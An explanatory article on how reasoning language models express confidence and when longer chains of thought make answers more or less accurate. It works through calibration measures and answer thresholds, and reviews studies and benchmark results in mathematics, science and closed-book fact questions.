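# Reasoning models and overconfident wrong answers in medicine, law and engineering

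## What are reasoning models, and when is a wrong answer overconfident?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train reasoning models to use many tokens on a chain of thought, the intermediate text in which the model tries an approach, checks a step and sometimes switches to another approach. OpenAI popularized reasoning models in late 2024 with o1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with R1. Raschka writes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that most language models were effectively reasoning models by mid-2026.

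The extra reasoning helps a good deal in mathematics and programming. That doesn't establish that a model is safer to rely on in medicine, law or engineering, where the person asking often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one and has to go by how sure the answer sounds. A doctor will probably check a wrong dose if it comes with a warning to do so, but may prescribe it without checking if there is no warning.

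### Between the question and the answer

A reasoning model first generates a chain of thought, then writes its answer with that text in its context. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the chain of thought can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The user normally sees none of it. OpenAI bills for these tokens but does not show them, and Google's *Gemini thinking* documentation describes an encrypted record of the reasoning, with a summary if the developer requests one. Readers therefore usually have to judge an answer without being able to follow the reasoning behind it.

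Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems in mathematics and code, and an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Raschka explains that DeepSeek's recipe did not reward the chain of thought itself, but that rewarding final answers was enough for the model to learn to work in steps, backtrack and correct itself.

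The reasoning budget is the amount of thinking a model may or should do on a question. Developers set it with a parameter in the request, and some applications let users choose it from a menu. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", but each model accepts only part of it. For example, its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, rejects "none". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels and always thinks. It returns an error if a request tries to turn thinking off or fix the number of thinking tokens.

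These levels are closer to instructions than to quotas. Anthropic's *Effort* page describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and on a hard enough problem the model still thinks at the lowest level. The model has to learn in training what the levels mean. One method, in Raschka's account, is to put the effort label in the prompt and subtract a little reward for every token, more at low effort and less at high. (OpenAI has not published how it does this for its own flagship models, so for those Raschka is guessing from the company's open ones.)

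Hard limits work differently. Google's cap on output stops the model mid-process, so a developer can pay for a long stretch of thinking and receive no answer. With NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the developer's software can end the chain of thought near a chosen token count and make the model answer from what it has so far. This difference matters when interpreting experiments on "more thinking", because a model that has learned to be brief and a model that software interrupts halfway may use the same number of tokens, but the interrupted model has to answer from unfinished reasoning.

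Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran Claude Fable 5.1 through its benchmark suite at all five effort levels. The model used 13.1 million tokens at low, the lowest level, and 143.7 million at max, the highest, or eleven times as many. Its score on the company's composite index rose from 58 to 66.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The obvious way to learn how sure a model is of its answer is to ask it, which gives the model's stated confidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked for an answer together with a confidence between 0 and 100. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models pick one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Asking takes almost no extra work and can be done with any model. However, the model generates the figure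 in the same way as the rest of its reply, and nothing in that process ensures that answers given with a confidence of 95 are right 95% of the time. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the figure's place in the reply also matters, since a model can base it only on the question if it comes before the thinking, but can also use the chain of thought if it comes afterwards.

Researchers can also measure confidence from the probabilities a language model computed for each token of its response. They usually take the geometric mean over the whole response, so that length alone does not lower the score. This fails for reasoning models, because thousands of unimportant thinking tokens outweigh the few that carry the answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore includes a version that counts only the final answer's tokens. The larger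 obstacle is that the companies behind the leading closed models generally do not release token probabilities, which is why Mei and colleagues, like many others, use stated confidence.

A third figure comes from asking the model the same question 20 times, with the usual randomness in its word choice, and counting how often the same answer comes back. If 17 of the 20 answers match, the figure is 85%. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes 20 runs. It also measures something slightly different from what the user wants. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) separates uncertainty about a question, taken over all the chains of thought the model might have written, from uncertainty about an answer given the one chain it did write. Repetition measures the first, but a user who asks once has a single answer, which could be one of the three that differed.

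Developers can also combine these methods. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests stated confidence, agreement, and a combination of the two. The measures below apply to a confidence figure from any source, because they need only a number between 0 and 1 for each answer and a record of whether the answer was right.

### Measuring confidence, with 100 answers

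Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A model is overconfident on a group of answers when its confidence exceeds the share that are right. One wrong answer at 90% confidence does not show overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten such answers wrong. Twenty-five wrong answers out of a hundred at 90% would show overconfidence.

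Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 80 of the answers at 95% confidence, and 64 of those are right. It gives the other 20 at 65% confidence, and 12 of those are right. The model is overconfident because its average confidence is 89% but its accuracy is 76%. Most of the gap comes from the answers it gave at 95% confidence, of which only 80% are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. Sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

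$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. In the example, ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13. Mei and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, which is 0.15 here. Because ECE takes absolute values, an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one. ECE also depends somewhat on how many bins the researcher uses.

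The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_j$ of each answer and the outcome $z_j$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_j - z_j)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, each of the 16 wrong answers at 95% adds 0.9025, so together they contribute 14.44 of the total of 19.45. Dividing that total by 100 gives a score of about 0.19. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$.

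AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, asks only about order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

The example has 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones, which makes 1,824 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 512 pairs (64 × 8), the wrong answer does in 192 (12 × 16), and the other 1,120 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (512 + 560) / 1,824, or about 0.59. A coin toss would give 0.5, as *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes. This model's confidence is therefore only a weak guide to which of its answers are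 wrong.

Suppose a second model gets the same 76 questions right but gives every answer a confidence of 76%. All 100 answers fall in one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But because right and wrong answers have the same confidence, any cut-off that flags one mistake flags every answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this case as the reason for reporting AUROC beside ECE. The table adds a third version, which keeps the first model's answers but changes their confidence from 95% to 80% and from 65% to 60%.

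| Confidence on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 80 answers, 65% on 20 | 0.13 | 0.1945 | 0.59 |
| Relabelled as 80% and 60% | 0 | 0.1760 | 0.59 |
| 76% on every answer | 0 | 0.1824 | 0.50 |

The model that cannot flag a mistake scores better than the original on two of the three measures, including the Brier score, which partly accounts for ranking. Relabelling fully corrects calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged because the order of the answers stays the same. Weak ranking is therefore harder to fix from outside the model. A lookup table can correct a model that reliably gives 95% confidence when it is right 80% of the time, but it cannot separate the 16 wrong answers from the 64 right ones that carry the same label.

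Real models with similar calibration errors can also differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When Yoon and colleagues put trivia questions to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model without the long thinking, it had an accuracy of 72% and an ECE of 0.129, almost the same as in the example. But its AUROC was 0.77, so its confidence was a much better guide to which answers to doubt. Users need this information too, and a report that only calls a model "well calibrated" or "poorly calibrated" leaves it out.

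### When to answer

What a user should do with a confidence figure depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one cost $c$, and declining earn 0, where declining means saying "I don't know" or handing the question on to someone else. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average $p - (1-p)c$. That is better than nothing only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer carries no penalty, the model should always guess. If the penalty equals the reward for a right answer, the model should answer only when it is at least 50% confident. A penalty 9 times the reward raises that threshold to 90%, and a penalty 99 times the reward raises it to 99%.

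A question is high-stakes when, compared with declining to answer, a wrong answer does many times as much harm as a right one does good, so that only a high chance of being right justifies an answer. The stakes depend on how the answer will be used, not on the subject: a question about a drug's maximum dose is low-stakes in a pub quiz and high-stakes on a hospital ward. They also depend on who else is available. If declining does harm $d$, as in an emergency with no specialist to call, the chance of being right needed to justify an answer falls to $(c-d)/(1+c)$. With $c$ at 9 and $d$ at 4, an answer with an even chance of being right is as good as declining.

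With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the threshold for answering is 90% confidence. The first model in the example is 95% confident in 80 of its answers, so it gives those. It would score 40 points if 95% of them were right. In fact it earns 64 points for right answers and loses 144 for wrong ones, ending at −80. The second model, which always states 76%, declines every question and scores 0, which is useless but much better. With a penalty of 3, the threshold falls to 75%. The first model gives the same 80 answers, declines the rest and scores 16, while the second answers everything and scores 4. The first model is just as overconfident as before, but this does no harm because the answers it labels 95% are right 80% of the time, which is still above the threshold.

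Overconfidence affects a decision when the threshold falls between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, the 16 wrong answers at 95% are overconfident in this sense, because a calibrated figure would have fallen below the threshold and kept them from being used. With a penalty of 3, the 64 right answers given at the same confidence outweigh the 16 errors.

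### Two ways of counting wrong answers

Once a model may decline, accuracy no longer fixes how many wrong answers it gives, and two different percentages are in circulation. The wrong-answer share is wrong answers divided by all the questions asked. The hallucination rate, as the benchmark AA-Omniscience counts it, is wrong answers divided by the questions the model did not answer correctly:

$$\text{wrong-answer share} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

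In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 closed-book questions in fields including health, law and engineering. Closed-book means the model must answer from memory, without search or documents. They told each model that declining was better than a wrong answer, and scored 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which is the rule above with a penalty of 1. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

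A model's hallucination rate and its share of wrong answers can give quite different impressions of it. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, according to Artificial Analysis. The figures for its predecessor, Fable 5, were 65.4% and 63.6%. The hallucination rate rose by nine points, but it applies only to the questions each model failed to get right, about a third of the total. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from about 22% to about 24%. The extra right answers offset that increase, so the two models' net scores were level. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model in the original 2025 test, had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but it got so few questions right that its wrong answers still came to about 22% of all questions.

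Both measures are useful. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it lacks the right one, while the wrong-answer share measures how often a user will encounter an error. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* confuses the two. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers over all answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which cannot both be shares of the same total. By the benchmark's definition, the model was wrong on about 40% of the questions.

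Scores have risen a lot since 2025. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a later version without the questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies that it gets about 12% of questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it must get less than 4% of questions wrong. Fable 5.2 leads because the test deducts only 1 point for a wrong answer. If the test deducted 9 points, Fable 5.2's net score would drop to about −29, while Argon's would stay positive as long as it answered roughly 30% of questions correctly. That comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have declined more often if it had been told about the larger penalty.

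## When does longer thinking make answers less accurate?

Claude Fable 5.1 scored eight points higher on Artificial Analysis' index at its highest effort level than at its lowest, and on some kinds of problem the gain from longer thinking is far larger. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models at low and high effort settings on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. The questions come in groups of four, each made up of an original and three variants with the same logic but different names, wording or layout. For the main score, a model passes a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four separate tries.

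### Large gains on symbols, small ones on pictures

At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 57% of the groups that involve arithmetic, sorting, editing strings of letters or obeying awkward constraints. At its highest effort setting, it passed 98%. Raising the effort helped much less on questions about images.

| Groups passed, low effort → highest effort tested | Mathematical and symbolic tasks | Vision |
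|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% → 83.3% | 58.3% → 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% → 93.3% | 62.1% → 47.9% |

Averaged over the 18 models, the higher setting added 28.5 points on tasks with awkward constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects in a picture. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score fell, but this is only weak evidence that longer thinking can hurt there, because the test has 51 vision groups and each score has a margin of about 13 points either way. The small average gain matters because misread images were the main source of error. When Kelly and colleagues had another model sort the wrong answers by cause, it attributed 73% to visual perception. A model can recheck a sum in its chain of thought, but if it has miscounted the keys on a ring, it will probably reason from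 the wrong number.

A model set to "high effort" may still think very little. Astra jumped from 57% to 98% as its thinking grew from almost nothing (an average of 14 tokens per question at low effort) to a short paragraph (204 tokens at its highest effort). Gemini 4 Neon's overall score went from 87% to 86% as its thinking grew from 787 tokens at low effort to 9,852 at its highest. Scores don't always stay flat at these lengths, since Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, rose from 11% to 42% over a similar range.

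The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 86% of the groups on average. Astra's results show which errors the extra thinking removed. At both settings, it could solve about 98% of the questions at least once in four tries. The share it solved on all four tries rose from 91% to 97.5%. Thinking got rid of nearly all the occasional slips and left about 2% of questions that Astra gets wrong practically every time. Asking again would not expose those errors. (The rates themselves say little about everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.)

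### Tasks built to make thinking backfire

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for problems on which more thinking lowers accuracy. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, and varied the length of the thinking in two ways. In the forced version, the prompt set a reasoning budget with phrases such as "think harder" and, for most models, a number of tokens. In the natural version, the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis without mentioning a budget. They then drew five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

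The simplest task was to count two fruits, an apple and an orange. Between the description of the fruits and the question, the prompt included one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code. The answer was always 2. With little or no thinking, Opus 4 was almost perfect. As its thinking grew longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with the numerical distractors, and to about 80% with the code when the prompt dictated how long it should think. R1 did much worse. With five numerical distractors, its accuracy fell from about 70% among its shortest answers to 30% among its longest, but only when it chose the length itself.

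In the chains of thought, a model gets distracted, finds the simple answer, and then returns to the irrelevant details, apparently because it is trying to use everything in the prompt, which is often a good habit. Gema and colleagues also disguised counting questions as famous puzzles. One states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models tended to name the paradox and apply its complicated solution. When forced to think for longer, Opus 4 and R1 got worse at these questions, while o3 did better when extra distractors obscured the familiar wording. Models in late 2026 still make this kind of mistake. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed.

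In a second task, which was closer to professional judgement, the models had to predict students' grades from records of their study hours, sleep, stress and other habits. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with actual grades. Opus 4 relied mostly on them when it answered without thinking. When forced to think longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict little, and its predictions got worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, Qwen3-32B improved, and o3 showed no clear trend. According to one caption in the paper, every model got worse, but the paper's text and table contradict this. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades, longer thinking did not worsen predictions for eight of the nine models.

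The third task was 200 logic puzzles, on grids from 5×5 to 8×8, in which the solver uses clues to work out who has which property. When the models chose their own length, longer answers were less accurate. Forced thinking gave mixed results, and Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. The 16,000-token limit left enough room, since even the largest grid needs about 6,400 tokens if all goes well. The models worked through the clues in order in their shortest answers, but in their longest they tried one hypothesis after another and expressed doubt about deductions they had already made.

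In many of the tests, longer thinking did not make the models less accurate. On four ordinary arithmetic tests, one of which adds irrelevant information to school word problems, the models stayed accurate however long they thought. With code as the distractor, o3 became more accurate under forced thinking, though from a lower starting point. With numerical distractors, forced thinking barely changed its accuracy. Gema and colleagues also tried tasks on which larger models are known to do worse than smaller ones, and longer thinking had little effect there.

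The harm depends on the task and the model, and it took some effort to find. The counting result is worth testing on patient records and case files because they contain plenty of true but irrelevant detail. But a question about fruit with Python code in the middle is very different from a discharge summary, and the nine models are now more than a year old.

### Does the length cause the error?

R1's fall in accuracy from 70% to 30% is weak evidence that longer thinking does harm. Ranking five answers to the same question by length rules out the explanation that hard questions attract answers that are both long and wrong. But an answer may still run long because it has already gone wrong. A model that makes a mistake can meet contradictions, backtrack and try again, which adds tokens. R1 showed no such decline when the experimenters set the token budget.

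The evidence that longer thinking lowers accuracy is stronger for Opus 4 because its accuracy on the counting questions fell in both versions. In the forced version, accuracy dropped when the researchers changed the instruction, so the instruction caused the drop, but the reason could be either the extra thinking or the wording. Being told to "ultrathink" might lead the model to treat a simple question about an apple and an orange as a trick question.

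Other studies suggest that length is often a symptom of difficulty rather than a cause of error. *LongReasonArena* (2025) found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones, and that a considerable part of the extra length came from revisiting unstable or incorrect hypotheses. *MolecularIQ* (2026) found the same pattern in chemistry among the ten best models it tested, and suggests that models write more when they have difficulty with a problem. But comparisons like these can mix easy questions with hard ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested reasoning about other people's beliefs, found that errors were concentrated among extremely long answers, most clearly on the hardest of its three benchmarks.

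Comparing answers to the same question is fairer. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured each answer's length against the average length of the correct answers to that question. On easy questions, length hardly affected accuracy, and on the hardest ones the model failed at any length. On questions that the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct answer, and it fell as answers got shorter or longer than that. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes this inverted U as common.

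Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found even less of an effect in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They split the answers to each graduate-level science question at the median length, and accuracy was about the same in both halves. But among the longer answers, a larger share of the error came from the model giving different answers on different tries rather than repeating the same wrong one. That kind of error is better for a user because asking twice may reveal it.

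An unusually long chain of thought is therefore a reason to doubt an answer, even if the length did not cause the error. Cutting the chain short would not necessarily have produced a better answer.

### Right answers that models abandon

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Past the Answer* by cutting off finished chains of thought at each line break. After each cut, they added a sentence announcing that the model had suddenly got the answer, then made the model answer. This showed what the model would have answered at each point.

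On AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, Qwen3 finished with the right answer 58% of the time, but at some point in its reasoning it would have given the right answer 92% of the time. It therefore reached the right answer and then lost it on a third of the questions. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test in graduate-level science, it finished with the right answer on 56% of questions and lost it on another 22%. InternS1, a second model, lost right answers at almost the same rates. Models that reason about images lost the right answer on about 10% of questions on average.

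No real system could reach that 92%, because stopping at the first right answer requires knowing which answer is right. The method also gives the model a fresh attempt at every line of its chain, and Qwen3's chains on AIME averaged 370 lines. On a multiple-choice question, a model that keeps switching among four options will eventually reach the correct one. Luck can't explain the whole result, though, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are hard to hit by accident. In the tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues also found losses more often on questions with free-form answers (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), whereas guessing would tend to produce the opposite pattern.

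Some of the lost answers were therefore probably real, but a stopping rule that a developer could use did not recover them. On these tests, later thinking corrected more answers than it ruined. When the researchers stopped each model on the image tests once its answer had stayed the same for five lines, the thinking was half as long, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of questions on which a model reached the right answer and lost it rose from 10% to 18%. Stopping after two unchanged lines lowered accuracy further, to 63.2%. Without thinking, Qwen3 got only 25% of the AIME questions right.

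A judge model labelled 4,842 of the correct answers that the models lost in the image tests. It attributed most of the losses to faulty logic or a new, mistaken reading of the picture, and few to bad arithmetic. In one case, the question was which animal would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. One model correctly answered krill, then changed its answer to herring, although it stated in its explanation that herring would increase.

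In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tried to find the length at which more thinking starts to reduce accuracy. They forced two open models, each with 32 billion parameters, to think for set lengths between 500 and 16,000 tokens. If a model was about to finish early, the software added "Wait", and at the limit it cut the thinking off. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of the better model, a version of DeepSeek R1, rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. On a separate set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, extra thinking began to lose more right answers than it gained at about 2,000 tokens for the easiest problems and about 8,000 for the hardest.

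Zhou and colleagues also counted every answer that flipped as the AIME budget grew:

| Flips from this budget up to 16,000 tokens | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 142 | 31 |
| 7,000 | 55 | 60 |
| 8,000 | 43 | 61 |
| 12,000 | 24 | 79 |

On these figures, thinking does more harm than good from about 7,000 tokens, but the counts can't be right as the paper defines them. The first row implies a net gain of 111 right answers on 60 problems. The last row has more right-to-wrong flips than the row above it, which is impossible because any flip after 12,000 tokens is also a flip after 8,000. The final drop in accuracy is only about half a problem out of 60. Longer thinking plausibly starts to reduce accuracy sooner on easy problems than on hard ones, since a model needs less thinking to solve them, but the evidence for the thresholds of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens is weak, especially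 for current models.

A model that abandons a correct answer while reasoning seems to be bad at returning to it. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, took cases where Qwen3-8B's answer partway through its thinking differed from its final one. When they showed the model both answers, unlabelled and in balanced order, and asked it to choose, it picked the final answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it in 7% of cases on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and never on a set of narrative puzzles. The model also repeated, after full reasoning, between 26% and 62% of the wrong answers it had given when answering immediately, depending on the test.

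### Fifty steps at 99%

There is an older argument that long reasoning must fail because errors accumulate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the usual version. If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the answer, then the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$P = p^n$$

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the steps in a fifty-step solution right about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$). If any single error makes the final answer wrong, about four in ten answers will be wrong.

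Now suppose that the model checks its work and repairs a share $r$ of its slips. A step then goes wrong only if the model slips and misses the slip:

$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

If checking repairs four errors in five, it raises the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.8%, and the chance of getting through fifty steps successfully is 90%. That chance falls to half after about 346 steps, compared with 69 without checking. This is a large part of the case for training models to backtrack, and it shows why longer thinking can help even though every extra step could introduce an error.

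None of the assumptions holds exactly, including the 99% accuracy per step. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. GPT-5 could do 2,176 such steps in one go and get the total right at least 80% of the time, which by the formula means one slip in roughly 10,000 steps. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 steps, or one slip in about 1,900. But these steps are trivial, and an adding task can't measure how often a model wrongly decides whether a drug interaction applies to a particular patient. If the model has the underlying fact wrong, rereading its own work may not help.

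The error rate can also rise as a task gets longer. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy drops quickly over long sequences even when every step is simple. Sinha and colleagues traced part of the decline to the influence of models' own earlier mistakes. When they planted more wrong totals in the earlier turns of a conversation, ordinary models made more errors later. Larger models were just as susceptible. By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking switched on held steady at the hundredth turn even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, those models no longer had access to their chains of thought from earlier turns, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can ignore a mistake it made earlier in the same chain.

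Errors are also not always independent, which sometimes helps the model. GPT-6.2 Astra answers correctly on 97.8% of single tries at Humanity's First Exam questions. If its errors fell at random, it would get all of sixteen tries right about 70% of the time. It actually does so 92% of the time, because its errors cluster on the same few questions, which leaves more sets of sixteen tries without an error.

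The most generous assumption is that a model fixes four in five of its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of three older models in which the most accurate one fixed only 16.7% of its own errors without outside feedback. At that rate, a model has a 66% chance of getting all fifty steps right, barely better than with no checking. Current reasoning models probably do better, since their training rewards catching a mistake before the final answer, but Shen and Yao's results suggest that a model's checks often share the bias that produced the error.

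The formula also assumes that checking never spoils a step that was right, and the abandoned answers show that it can. If it spoils a share $s$ of the right steps, the chance of success becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r) - ps\bigr)^n$$

When each step is 99% accurate, right steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so a checker that rarely spoils a right step can still do more harm than good. If it fixes four in five wrong steps but spoils one right step in 100, the chance of getting fifty steps all right falls to 55%, which is lower than with no checking. It breaks even when it spoils about one right step in 124. The same arithmetic helps explain why Opus 4 lost accuracy on the fruit questions. Its first answer was almost always right, so further thinking had many chances to introduce an error and very few to correct one. On AIME, Qwen3's immediate answer was wrong three times out of four,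 so further thinking could correct far more errors.

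## Can longer thinking supply a fact the model does not know?

A model can catch its own mistake in a sum because it has the numbers it needs. But it cannot calculate the year someone won an award, and if it retained nothing about that year from training, it has nothing to check a guess against. The same is true of much of what professionals look up, such as a drug's licensed maximum dose or the date of a judgment.

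*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions and varied how long they thought. The experiments ran between June 2025 and March 2026, so the models are older ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and several small open models.

### Fourteen models on three closed-book tests

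The study used 800 questions from SimpleQA, each asking for a single fact, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Another 600 came from FACTS Parametric, whose questions are written like search engine queries (one reads "highest hockey stadium in india"). The 824 questions in FRAMES require a model to combine facts, for example to name the Pink Floyd album from the year Picasso died.

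To lengthen the thinking, the researchers raised the effort level for OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini, and the number of thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, they added "Wait" whenever the model was about to finish, up to 12 times. They instructed the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", but dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because those two then declined more than 80% of the questions. GPT-4o mini graded the answers and disagreed with human graders on 2 of 300.

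Longer thinking hardly improved accuracy in most cases. o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points when its thinking was nearly three times as long. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, but gained nothing more at high effort. The two Gemini 2.5 models were the main exception. They gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA as their thinking budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smallest budget often cut off their reasoning. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens added nothing.

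On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers (which Zhao and colleagues call the hallucination ratio) rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

### More answers, but little more knowledge

To find out where the new errors came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same question after shorter and longer thinking. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer 95.0% of the SimpleQA questions that it got wrong only at high effort. The figure was over 85% on the other two tests. Longer thinking mostly turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer, whereas in mathematics the models abandoned right answers they had already found. Some responses would also have changed between two runs at the same effort, but random variation doesn't explain a 25-point rise in the share of wrong answers.

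Answering more often could still be worthwhile if enough of the extra answers were right. At low effort, GPT-5 answered 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 14.9% wrongly, and declined the rest. The study also reports an F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions a model attempted. GPT-5's F-score stayed at around 52% even when it used ten times as many thinking tokens. Since its share of wrong answers rose by nine percentage points, this F-score implies that it answered about 44% of the questions correctly. For every 100 questions, the extra thinking therefore added roughly two right answers and nine wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good.

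Two models gave fewer wrong answers when they thought for longer. Grok-3 mini's wrong-answer share fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA and 8 points on FACTS Parametric. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output improved by more than 12 points on SimpleQA. But both models mostly replaced wrong answers with "I don't know", which accounted for 93.1% of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided on SimpleQA and 88.8% of those that the DeepSeek model avoided. That is still an improvement for high-stakes questions, although longer thinking did not supply the missing facts. Zhao and colleagues leave open why longer thinking makes some models more cautious and others less so. Models' general tendency to guess probably comes from training, as a later section explains.

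Using the extra tokens for repeated tries had a more consistent effect. When the researchers took a majority vote over 15 answers, the share of wrong answers fell for all five models tested, by 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and about 5 for o3-mini. Accuracy again stayed roughly flat for most of them, and most of the avoided errors became "I don't know", presumably because a model's guesses vary from one try to the next, which splits the vote among different wrong answers.

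### From "maybe" to "fairly sure"

One SimpleQA question is about the year John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which was 1993. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014 in a few lines, wrote that it was uncertain and declined to answer.

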